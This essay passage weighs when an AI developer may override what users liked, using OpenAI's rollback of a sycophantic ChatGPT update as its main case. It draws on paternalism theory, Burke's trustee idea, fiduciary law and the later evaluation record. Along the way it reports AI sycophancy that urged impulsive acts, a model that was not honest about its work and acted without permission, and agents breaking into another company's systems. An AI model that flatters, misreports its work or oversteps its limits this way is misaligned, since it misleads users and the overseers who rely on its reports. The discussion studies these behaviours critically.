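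False beliefs can justify an override even if nobody set out to deceive. Suppose a woman is about to sign a five-year lease on a shop because she thinks the chatbot has weighed her plan impartially. She is like the person approaching the damaged bridge, and a soft paternalist could delay her long enough to tell her that the chatbot is sycophantic. Her end is a profitable shop, and the developer would be correcting only her means.

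The bridge example also limits what a developer may do on the grounds that users hold false beliefs. If a user understands that the chatbot flatters everyone and still wants its opinion, a soft paternalist has to let her have it. False beliefs therefore justify informing people first, and withdrawing the flattery only if that fails or comes too late. Informing them may well fail, since the warning labels that Ibrahim and colleagues tested hardly changed how much the chatbot swayed people. The stakes also matter, so a developer may leave people alone if ChatGPT leads them to overestimate their poems, but not if it leads them to stop taking medication.

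Begon describes how soft paternalism can expand. Its defenders may want to ban a whole activity because people *often* do it without thinking clearly, or they may let their existing mistrust of certain groups determine what counts as a voluntary choice. A developer might decide that anyone who confides in a chatbot at night must be too distressed to know what they want. Arneson adds that some people's settled values include making impulsive decisions, so even a careless choice can be their own.

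Later regret is a weaker reason for overriding a choice than a false belief. Young people who start smoking to look stylish may know that older smokers tend to regret it. Arneson explains that on Feinberg's view their choice can still be voluntary, and their future regret does not entitle anyone to stop them now. When users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, their regret was useful evidence that something had gone wrong. But it would justify a soft paternalist in stepping in only if it showed that they were already mistaken or confused when they pressed send.

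A developer can also withdraw a product that does not do its job. A manufacturer could recall a bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too low, even if customers love it. The manufacturer needs no opinion about how customers should feel about their weight, because the point of a scale is to show what people weigh. OpenAI wrote that its goal for ChatGPT was to help people "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities", and a model that approves of almost every plan does little to help people make decisions.

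This is probably the best description of what OpenAI did, because the company had forbidden sycophancy in its own Model Spec before HH existed. The timing matters because a developer that could define its product's purpose after seeing the ratings could call anything it disliked a malfunction. The reason has less force when people want comfort rather than advice, since an app that promises encouragement is working as intended when it encourages them.

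None of these reasons applies to a widower who knows that his chatbot agrees with everyone. Every evening he tells it about his day, and it replies that he is coping well. He bases no decisions on these replies, they harm no one, and they are what the app promised him. A developer that removes them because it thinks he should find comfort in other people is telling him that he wants the wrong thing. This is hard paternalism, and it corrects his ends rather than his means, which Cholbi considers generally more objectionable.

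### The case for leaving adults alone

Critics of paternalism would say that many adults, like the widower, want comfort more than an accurate opinion, and that they do not need to justify this to a software company. Feinberg thought that a person's life belongs to that person alone, and that this includes the right "to be wrong". He warned that people who never get to make their own choices will lose the ability to make them. A choice can also matter to someone because it is theirs, even if another would have made them happier.

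The right not to know makes this objection stronger. Chomanski and Lauwaert retell the story of Dr. Fearful, a cheerful philosopher whose routine blood tests will show whether he is predisposed to dementia. He begs his doctor not to tell him the result, because he knows bad news would ruin his life. If he may decline to learn that, then someone who has written a mediocre novel for pleasure may surely decline to learn that it is mediocre.

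A developer's idea of what is healthy is not neutral. *Antagonistic AI* (2024) criticizes chatbots whose built-in ethics protect users but also shield the company from legal and political criticism. It sees a "latent paternalism" in the assumption that what is good for some people is good for all. A company that talks about its users' flourishing may be describing its own employees' habits, or whatever carries the least legal risk. According to *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), help becomes unjustified paternalism when the helper misjudges a person's goals and values. A developer can easily make this mistake with hundreds of millions of users it doesn't know. *Positive Alignment* (2026) leaves open whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing.

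When people say that they simply like their chatbot, developers can reply that this preference is adaptive, meaning that they have adjusted their wishes to a bad situation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* includes adaptive preferences among the reasons not to rely on clicks. Some lonely people may prefer a chatbot only because they have given up on friends. But Begon warns against assuming this about marginalized and vulnerable people, because the assumption makes it too easy to ignore what they want. A developer who makes it can dismiss the preferences of the users who depend most on its product.

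These are good arguments, and they seem decisive against changing the widower's chatbot for his own good, but they do less to defend HH. Dr. Fearful asked his doctor to say nothing, not to give him a false all-clear, and he would have had reason to be angry if he had made plans based on one. A chatbot can likewise respect an amateur novelist's wishes by keeping quiet about the book's faults without calling it a masterpiece.

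HH was no more neutral than the model that replaced it, because a flattering default also reflects a view of what people need. The objection about values therefore counts against any single default, and is a better argument for letting people choose than for giving them HH.

It also matters how much an override restricts people. Feinberg's absolute rule applied to criminal prohibitions, with their threat of prison, and he was willing to let governments discourage smoking through taxes. Arneson, who rejects even that rule, compares a seat belt law with a government that makes people live by one religion's strict rules. Both are paternalistic, but the seat belt law limits self-determination far less. When the limit is slight and the harm it prevents is enormous, Arneson thinks it would be fanatical to reject it. Losing a chatbot's tone after a few days is much closer to the seat belt law. So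 even if OpenAI was paternalistic toward people who knowingly enjoyed the flattery, it wronged them only slightly, if at all.

### OpenAI's earlier dispute over Replika

OpenAI's employees had argued about many of these questions in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Replika, an app for creating AI friends, was a customer of OpenAI and used its language model. Many people fell in love with their Replika companions, and sexual conversations were common. When the app began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies, according to Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI.

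Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In memos and on Slack, employees debated AI companionship and emotional manipulation. Krueger and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for "adult content".

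The two sides were largely addressing different concerns. The right of adults to have a romantic relationship with a chatbot is a good reply to someone who finds such relationships unhealthy, but not to Krueger's test results, because nobody who wanted a companion had asked for one that might give them dangerous instructions during a crisis. OpenAI had not trained the model to provide therapy, so its answers were a product fault for anyone who used it for therapy.

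The new rule did not closely match Krueger's findings either. It prohibited sexual content, but the tests had revealed dangerous advice, and Replika's users had described emotional dependence. Sexual content is neither necessary nor sufficient for dependence. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the rule, such as its reputation or the risk that children would use the apps. But if OpenAI meant to protect adult users from themselves, the rule restricted the conversations they could have and did little to prevent dangerous advice.

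## Judging whether an override is good stewardship

Krueger's objection to Replika makes most sense as a claim about what OpenAI owed people. On this view, because OpenAI could test how its model answered someone in a crisis and Replika's users couldn't, it owed them its judgment as well as a working product. The stewardship interpretation of the HH rollback applies the same idea to ChatGPT. Its defenders have to explain how a company can owe judgment to people who never chose it, and how those people could tell good judgment from self-interest.

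### Burke's answer to the voters of Bristol

After winning a seat in Parliament for Bristol on November 3, 1774, Edmund Burke argued in *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* that a representative owes voters "not his industry only, but his judgment", and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. He was disagreeing with a colleague who had just told the city's voters that they should be able to bind their representatives with instructions.

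Burke said that voters' wishes should carry great weight with their representative, who should always put their interest before his own. But he objected to binding instructions because voters would be deciding before the debate, perhaps three hundred miles from anyone who heard the arguments. He also thought a member should resist a hasty local opinion that was plainly bad for the rest of the country. He ended by promising to be the voters' friend and servant, and told them "a flatterer you do not wish for."

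Burke's point about hearing the arguments applies well to HH. Each person in the A/B test saw only their own conversations, while OpenAI could compare many people's and had heard its testers' doubts. In Burke's terms, OpenAI betrayed its users when it launched HH, because it set aside its own doubts and followed their ratings.

Political theorists call a representative who follows voters' expressed preferences a delegate, and one who follows their own judgment of what is best a trustee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Hanna Pitkin thought representation needs elements of both: representatives must be free to act on their own judgment, and their constituents must be able to authorize them and hold them to account. When a representative goes against constituents' preferences, Pitkin recommended examining the reasons the representative gives.

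Pitkin (1967) also pointed out in *The Concept of Representation* that Burke's view assumes people's interests have an "objective, impersonal, unattached reality". If they do, a wise trustee can discover them without asking. Some interests of ChatGPT's users are like this. A person who has stopped taking medication they need is worse off if a chatbot congratulates them, whatever feedback they give. But how warm a chatbot should be seems to depend only on what people want. Burke's argument therefore supports overriding the worst of HH's replies much better than it supports overriding its general tone. The encyclopedia adds that Pitkin never properly explained how to identify objective interests, so a developer could mistake its own taste for users' interests.

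### What users have instead of a vote

Bristol's voters had chosen Burke and could vote him out. The editor of a modern edition of Burke's speech thinks Burke was probably right on the issues where he defied them. But his defiance made the voters so unhappy that he had no chance of winning in 1780, and he withdrew. His patron, Lord Rockingham, then gave him a safe seat elsewhere, which allowed him to continue his career.

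The main weakness of the comparison is that ChatGPT's users can neither elect nor remove OpenAI. They can leave, but leaving is a poor substitute for voting. A person who leaves over one fault also gives up everything they like about the product. People also leave only over faults they notice, and those most affected by flattery may be the least likely to notice it. If a candid update drives some users away and a flattering one keeps them, a developer even loses users by being the better steward.

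People can get good representatives without elections. The encyclopedia describes political scientist Jane Mansbridge's distinction between two models of accountability. In the sanctions model, people monitor a representative whose interests differ from theirs and punish bad behavior. In the selection model, people look for a representative who already has reasons of their own to do what the people want. ChatGPT's users are badly placed to do either, since they cannot see most of what OpenAI does and do not appoint the people who do it.

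In its postmortem, OpenAI wrote that it is "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". This is a fair acceptance of blame, because OpenAI trained the model and decided to launch it. But declaring that responsibility does not give the company the right to interpret people's wishes. To earn that right, it would have to make it possible for them to check whether it was interpreting their wishes well.

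### The duties of a doctor or lawyer

Patients do not elect their doctors either, and they usually cannot tell whether a doctor's advice is good. The law therefore makes doctors and lawyers fiduciaries, who owe special duties to the people who trust them to act on their behalf. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed extending such duties to online companies. His *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014) explains that a fiduciary must act with care and loyalty. Loyalty usually means avoiding conflicts of interest and not using the client's property for personal benefit, and it may also mean disclosing how the fiduciary handles that property.

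In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2015) treats personal information as the entrusted property. He argues that online companies resemble professionals because they encourage people to trust them while keeping their operations secret. Their duties could be narrower than a doctor's, depending on the kind of trust they invite.

HH is not an obvious case for this theory, because a flattering reply does not leak anyone's secrets. But ChatGPT's memory draws on what users have confided, and OpenAI trained the model on their clicks. A developer that uses people's disclosures to work out which praise will bring them back comes close to using their information against them. Nobody has shown that OpenAI set out to do this.

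In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen argue that Balkin's proposal is seriously flawed, using Facebook as their example. Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests will often conflict with those of users. The company supplies access to a network, not expert judgment about each customer's situation. Clients also normally understand and approve the main terms of a fiduciary relationship, but surveys suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users do not know that it collects data to classify their interests. Pozen (2019), in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, warns that the idea could encourage an "enervating complacency" about these companies' power and distract from stronger regulation.

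The objection about expertise is weaker against ChatGPT, which answers individual questions about people's health, work and marriages. The objection about shareholders applies to OpenAI too, particularly since it adopted a new for-profit structure in October 2025. Subscribers pay OpenAI directly, which gives it more reason to please them than Facebook has when only advertisers pay, but the trouble with HH began with pleasing subscribers.

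In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Andrew Tuch defends Balkin against Khan and Pozen. He argues that they misdescribe corporate law and that fiduciary law has adapted to other businesses, such as asset management. That may answer the legal objection, but the financial temptation remains, and it matters most for judging an override.

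Several writers now want to apply these duties to AI. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, would forbid companies that have a fiduciary relationship with users from exploiting those users' emotional reliance, and would take into account how a system presents itself. A product marketed as a therapist would be an extreme case. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, treats the duty as a principle for designing chatbots. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* recommends classifying the developers of AI agents as fiduciaries, especially where the stakes are high, but says this would require action by standards bodies, federal regulators and Congress. For now, users mostly have to judge a developer by its conduct.

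### Five tests for an unelected steward

These arguments suggest five tests, each of which partly makes up for something that users lack.

| Test | Why users need it |
|---|---|
| The developer published its standard beforehand | Otherwise it can decide what users' interests are after seeing the ratings |
| Outsiders can inspect the evidence | Users cannot monitor the company themselves |
| The developer gives its reasons to the people affected | They have little else by which to judge its decision |
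| People can contest the decision | They cannot vote the developer out |
| The developer has no hidden gain | A steward has to put other people's interests before its own |

OpenAI does best on the first test. The February 12 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), which came ten weeks before HH, told the model not to agree to everything "like a sycophant" and allowed it to "politely push back". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version, lists the rule against sycophancy at the "user" level. A user-level rule is a default that holds unless someone explicitly asks for something else, whereas hints can be enough to override a guideline.

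This detail strengthens the case against HH. A thumbs-up is not an explicit request for flattery, and under OpenAI's own rules, a hint from one user should not have switched off the default even for that user. By training on many such clicks, OpenAI weakened the default for everyone.

Someone who liked HH could still quote the same document. In the April 11 version, in force at the launch, OpenAI promised to maximize users' autonomy "to the extent it is safe and feasible" and to "avoid being paternalistic". But the rule against sycophancy was more specific than those general aims, and a user who wanted praise could also have asked for it.

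OpenAI can change the standard, which weakens it as a safeguard. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI writes that when training produces behavior that conflicts with the document, it treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the behavior or the document. In April 2025, it could in principle have kept HH and deleted the rule, but the deletion would have been public because OpenAI publishes dated versions that anyone can compare.

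OpenAI does badly on evidence. It had no deployment test for sycophancy, so it could not reliably tell whether a new model followed the company's rule. Outsiders knew even less. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that OpenAI revealed more about its evaluation process only because of the incident, which the paper uses as an example of the gap between what developers promise and what their models do.

OpenAI has since published *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which describes 596 prompts that cover 225 parts of the Model Spec. One of OpenAI's own models grades each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median grade is at least 6. GPT-4o passed 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The older models likely scored lower in part because the Model Spec had changed since OpenAI trained them.

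Outsiders can now examine how OpenAI measures compliance, which is progress. But 596 prompts come to fewer than three per part of the document, and Guo and Wolfe call the result a "low-resolution view". A model could flatter people far too much and still score well overall. OpenAI also wrote the rules and supplied the model that does the grading. To judge a particular override, outsiders would need the results for the versions OpenAI was choosing between, and OpenAI has not published those for HH and GG.

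OpenAI gave specific reasons for the rollback within days. It said the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and it conceded that its release notes for HH had not contained enough information. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* lists questions for judging such companies, including whether they give details of who was accountable and how they remedied the problem. OpenAI described the remedy but did not name anyone accountable.

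OpenAI later made a broader promise in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec: to be transparent about "the important rules and reasons" behind its models' behavior, including when it makes significant changes through system messages. By that standard, OpenAI itself should have explained the new system prompt of April 27, whose wording users learned because an outsider extracted it.

Users had little opportunity to contest either decision. They could complain in public, but the postmortem mentions no procedure for appeals. OpenAI withdrew HH within four days after people who hated it complained, but it had no duty to listen to them. A real appeals procedure would need someone outside the launch team to consider each appeal, answer it and, if the appeal was good, get the decision changed.

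### What OpenAI and Anthropic now promise

The first test depends on what the published standard contains, so it helps to compare two. OpenAI last updated its Model Spec on August 18, 2026. Among other changes, it clarified how its models should respond to false or unsupported premises and how they should relate to teenagers. Anthropic published its counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training.

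| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A default against it, which users can change by explicit request; no white lies that amount to sycophancy | No flattery, and no white lies even to be kind |
| Reliance | The model should support people's real-world ties and not encourage isolation or emotional dependence | Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection |
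| Autonomy | As many rules as possible sit at levels that users can change | Claude weighs welfare against autonomy, and usually favors autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the person who chooses it |
| The company's gain | The model should serve users' benefit, not revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site" | Claude should not aim for engagement, and Anthropic's interests get no special weight in its advice |

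HH would have violated both documents. They differ more in how easily an outsider could catch a violation. OpenAI ranks its rules and gives examples of good and bad replies, so two readers have a fair chance of agreeing on whether a reply breaks a rule. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment, which may work better in situations nobody foresaw but makes the standard harder to check. A developer that accepts only the reliance people would endorse on reflection has to estimate what they would endorse, and it can get this wrong without anyone noticing.

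The widower who tells his chatbot about his day could probably keep doing so under either company's standard. He could ask OpenAI's model for constant encouragement, and he would endorse his reliance on Claude if he thought about it. Anthropic also wants Claude to care whether people like him have other support.

Both are promises about how a model should behave. They do not tell outsiders what pressures the people who train it are under.

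### Return visits and the "Code Orange"

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI began counting its users more carefully in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who had joined OpenAI to develop products and later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial. Colleagues who were used to impressing people with research demonstrations asked why it would matter whether anyone used the product. By April 2025, return visits mattered enough to OpenAI to count in HH's favor.

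Wanting users to return is a legitimate aim. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, calls it "healthy engagement", and a product that nobody returns to is probably not much use. But OpenAI's own research gives reason for caution. With a team at MIT, the company analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have made them worse off, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, if OpenAI judges ChatGPT by return visits, these users count as its greatest successes.

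The pressure to increase usage was clearer that autumn. In August 2025, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and better at pushing back against delusions. In October, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each day, so that meant adding at least ten million.

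The memo shows that the company judging whether warmth was good for users had also set itself a target that warmth could help it reach. It does not show that OpenAI made its model more flattering to reach that target, since a company can also gain users by making its product faster or more accurate. Sam Altman announced in the same month that ChatGPT could act like a friend again, but the reason he gave was that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers could then choose among several personalities, and many had asked for a warmer one.

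The promise about "non-beneficial time-on-site" would not prevent this conflict. The 5% goal concerns the number of daily active users, so a team could pursue it without aiming for longer visits. OpenAI also decides which time is beneficial. A stricter promise would bar managers from using certain named measures to choose between versions of a model, or require OpenAI to publish those measures alongside the decision.

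OpenAI had publicly stated its interest in protecting its reputation. The Model Spec in force at HH's launch listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its three main goals, so a user who suspected that embarrassment had influenced the rollback could have read about that interest. But OpenAI did not tell users about the product team's interest in return visits when it launched HH. The postmortem mentions only "usage patterns", and the importance of daily returns became clear from Hill and Valentino-DeVries's reporting. The launch therefore looks worse than the rollback on the fifth test.

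### Whether a costly override is more credible

People often trust a decision more when it costs the person who makes it. They have a good reason, which is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose p is the probability, before anything happens, that a developer mainly cares about its users. A caring developer would make a certain override with probability c, and a selfish one with probability s. After seeing the override, an observer should believe that the developer cares with probability

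c × p / (c × p + s × (1 − p))

Suppose an observer is 50% confident that a developer is a good steward, and that a good steward would make a particular override 60% of the time. If the override would lose many users, a selfish developer might make it only 10% of the time, so seeing it should raise the observer's confidence to 86%. If the override would save money, a selfish developer might make it as often as a good steward would, so the observer's confidence should stay at 50%.

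A company might charge a flat monthly fee and end every conversation at midnight on the grounds that late-night chatting is bad for sleep. The cutoff would also reduce what the company spends on computing for its heaviest users. The policy might be good for those users, but the company would have had a reason to adopt it anyway, so we would need independent evidence that it cares about their sleep.

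By this reasoning, the rollback is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. It gave up whatever extra return visits HH would have brought, but it also stopped a public embarrassment, and a selfish company would probably have done the same by April 27. OpenAI also gave up little by going back only as far as GG. Holding HH back on April 24 would have been much stronger evidence of good motives, because OpenAI would have sacrificed promising numbers and nobody outside would have thanked it. The change to GPT-5 is also better evidence than the rollback, if Turley was right that the safer model connected less well with users, although OpenAI had legal reasons to make that change too.

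A developer's willingness to lose users or revenue over an override is evidence that it is sincere, but not that its judgment is good. A developer that sincerely believes all friendly chatbots are harmful might give up millions of users and leave many of them worse off. An override can also be right when the developer gains from it. For example, removing dangerous advice is right even if it also lowers the company's legal bills. And a short-term loss of engagement can be a long-term investment, because people may stay longer with a chatbot they trust. When the developer loses nothing or profits from an override, the override should have to meet the other four tests more fully.

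### Courts and legislatures

Even if users cannot remove a developer, courts may be able to hold it accountable for its decisions. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. After they sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Raine's conversations began before HH existed, so a judgment about them would not be a judgment about the four days in April.

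Companies besides OpenAI face such cases. Browning (2026) describes wrongful death suits in several states against companies behind AI companions, chatbots that offer emotional support through a digital persona.

The claims in these suits are unproven allegations. The evidence that OpenAI knew about some of the dangers comes from outside the complaints. Krueger told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". That is a former insider's opinion about risks OpenAI had discussed for years, and it does not prove that OpenAI was legally at fault in any particular case.

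Lawsuits can help with two of the tests even before a verdict. Plaintiffs can often obtain internal documents, which might show how large HH's lead was and who approved the launch. Lawsuits also give people a way to contest what a company did.

Legislators are also considering rules. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, covers two chatbot bills from the last session there, laws that other states passed in the previous year, and proposals in Congress. A law could make parts of the five tests mandatory, such as publishing evidence, before anyone is hurt.

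Lawsuits over deaths push developers only toward overriding what users approved. A family can sue when a chatbot encourages a dangerous plan, but the widower would struggle to sue over losing a harmless comfort. A developer that thinks mainly about its legal risks will therefore tend to override too much, and it can describe this as concern for its users.

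## Choosing how to override, with a worked case

A developer that decides to override what users approved must also choose how. In April 2025, OpenAI first changed HH's system prompt and then rolled the model back. It could also have blocked the launch, offered HH as an option, or retrained the model to flatter less. A reason that justifies one of these may not justify another. HH's false praise was a good reason to withdraw it after people had used it for four days. If they had relied on it for a year, OpenAI might have owed them a corrected version first.

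### Six ways to withhold what users liked

| Form of override | What users lose | How easily the developer can reverse it | Whether users can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a launch | Improvements they have never used | Easily, by launching later | No, unless the company announces it |
| Reweighting a reward signal | Some of the flattery in every later conversation | Slowly, by training again | Only as an unexplained change of tone |
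| Changing the system prompt | Part of the behavior, at once | Within hours | Only if the company publishes the prompt or someone extracts it |
| Offering the behavior as an option | The convenience of having it by default | Easily | Yes |
| Rolling back | The whole update, including its good parts | In about a day, if the company keeps both versions | Yes, if they had noticed the update |
| Retiring a model | A model they may have used for years | Easily at first, less so once the company has moved on | Yes |

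Blocking a launch usually deprives users of the least, because nobody has got used to the new version. Users still go without the update's other improvements, which in HH's case included better handling of memories and scientific problems. The developer can try to release those improvements without whatever made the model flatter people. This may take several attempts, but if it works, users only have to wait longer.

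Reweighting comes closest to addressing the cause. The developer either adds a score that counts against flattery or gives users' clicks less weight in training, which was enough to make the candid reply score higher in the earlier invented example. But users cannot see these changes. They may notice that ChatGPT seems less warm this month without knowing whether OpenAI intended it, so they have nothing definite to object to. A developer that uses this method should therefore announce it.

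A new system prompt is the fastest remedy. OpenAI changed HH's system prompt on Sunday night, but the rollback took most of the following day because the company had to keep ChatGPT stable. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model that replaced GPT-4o, states that system prompts are easy to modify but have less effect than post-training changes. A new prompt is therefore a sensible first step while the developer prepares a more thorough fix.

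A rollback removes everything in the update and brings back the older version's faults, as users found when they returned to GG. Retiring a model is harder on people, because they have had time to build habits around it. OpenAI later retired GPT-4o. It also began sending some sensitive chats to a different model, which does not affect other conversations but can surprise the user partway through a chat.

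Making the behavior optional is the only form of override that lets people who disagree with the developer keep what they like. OpenAI has done this with tone. According to Fortune (2026), users of the newer models can choose a base style such as "friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. This suits matters of taste, and it would suit the widower who wants a kind word every evening.

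Offering a behavior as an option is a poor solution when the behavior harms someone else. The man who asks whether to cut off his sister might choose the flattering version, but his choice would not protect her. An option is also a poor solution to deception unless it is labeled honestly. Someone who selects "friendly" has asked for a pleasant tone but has not agreed to be told that a weak business plan is brilliant.

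The best form of override therefore depends on the reason for it and on how long people have had the behavior. Before a launch, blocking is easy and does little harm if it is a mistake. After a launch, a developer that finds a dangerous fault can change the prompt the same night, roll back the next day and retrain over the following weeks. If the only complaint is that some people dislike the tone, the developer can change the default and leave the old behavior available.

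### What OpenAI changed after April 2025

In its postmortem, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it had only proxy measurements or testers' impressions. It also planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase to some releases, so that interested users could comment before launch, and to include sycophancy tests in its deployment process. It would explain the known limitations of even small updates.

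The best evidence that OpenAI acted on its promise about sycophancy comes from GPT-5, which it released that August. OpenAI took conversations resembling real ones, scored the model's replies for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, where a lower score is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower "thinking" model 0.040. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

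The last two figures reflect a change in method. In April, OpenAI used its A/B test to find out whether people liked HH. In August, it also used an A/B test to measure how the model behaved toward users, which does not depend on whether they liked it.

The figures are hard to interpret for other reasons too. OpenAI reported how much sycophancy fell but not how common it had been. A 69% drop could take it from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. If OpenAI used similar scoring in training and testing, the model may also have learned to satisfy the scorer. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that the improvement was large but warns that penalizing obvious flattery could eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. OpenAI's figures can't rule this out, because a scorer can also miss subtle flattery.

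OpenAI has since blocked a launch over a different fault in a model's behavior. In September 2026, it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Zeff (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

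Deception was on the list of blocking concerns from May 2025, so scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra's release is good evidence that OpenAI meant that part of the promise. It is weaker evidence about what the company would do with another model like HH. Astra had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people want, while HH had done well on nearly every measurement and only the testers' impressions counted against it. Scrapping the release also suited OpenAI's public position. According to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Sam Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development.

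Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described another check that could stop a model. GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it widely inside the company. OpenAI introduced these evaluations after its agents broke into another company's systems. They mainly test whether a model respects restrictions, so a model that flatters users could still pass.

There is less evidence of the alpha phase. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing the model in April 2026. That feedback is useful, but the partners are not ordinary users who volunteered. Even a true opt-in test would not represent everyone, because it would also attract enthusiasts. But unlike users in the A/B test of HH, participants would know they were judging a new version and could explain what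 they disliked about it.

OpenAI has gone further with tests for emotional reliance. In May 2025, it admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its deployment process. By October, it had created a new set of test conversations for this, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and said that responses falling short of its standards had become 65–80% less common.

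Later tests are more demanding. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated long conversations designed to draw out bad replies about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. It checked every reply, whereas its standard tests check only the last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three subjects. These tests cover the areas where flattery can be most dangerous, but they don't cover bad advice on ordinary matters such as a shop lease.

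OpenAI has revealed the least about how it now uses ratings. In its August 2025 post on what it optimizes ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It did not say what had changed. The GPT-5 card, published three days later, shows that users' preferences still had a role in training. ChatGPT's new router, a program that decides which model should answer each message, learned from which replies people preferred, when they switched models, and whether answers were correct.

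The system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra describe a better use of feedback. OpenAI tested the new models on conversations in which users had reported a factual error. For GPT-6 Astra, it also measured how often the model repeated the reported error. This method uses a complaint as evidence of a specific fault that OpenAI can check, and it doesn't reward a model for being liked. Nobody outside the company knows whether this is the change OpenAI had in mind in August 2025.

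Outsiders might not notice if OpenAI went back to its old practice. Altman later declared a "code red" and told employees to improve ChatGPT's quality even if other projects had to wait, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. If the company judged quality mainly by clicks and return visits, it could bring back the pressure that produced HH without breaking any promise the public could check.

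### The cost of correcting too far

A developer that removes flattery can create a different problem. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used models for sycophancy and for what they call calibrated validation, which means acknowledging people's feelings and circumstances accurately and leaving their decisions to them.

In one of their examples, a team lead is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline, suspects it was deliberate, and wants help drafting a complaint. A sycophantic model agrees that the delay was deliberate because the team lead insists. A cold model points out that there is no proof and edits the complaint without mentioning the frustration. A good reply would acknowledge the frustration but not state the suspicion as fact.

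The benchmark contains 390 scenarios for sycophancy and 110 for validation. In each, a language model plays the user for five messages and adapts to what the tested model says. Another model then grades the conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues ran every model with a baseline instruction and again with an instruction to put accuracy first. They also ran four models with a balanced instruction to be accurate and to show warmth in proportion to what the user had shared.

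| Model | Instruction | Failed on sycophancy | Failed on validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Baseline | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Baseline | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Balanced | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |

The accuracy instruction made all eight models less sycophantic, but all eight also failed more often on validation. For five of them, the increase was too large to attribute to chance. About half of the validation failures were serious, whereas 93% of the remaining sycophancy was mild. A serious validation failure usually meant that the reply could have been written without knowing anything about the person.

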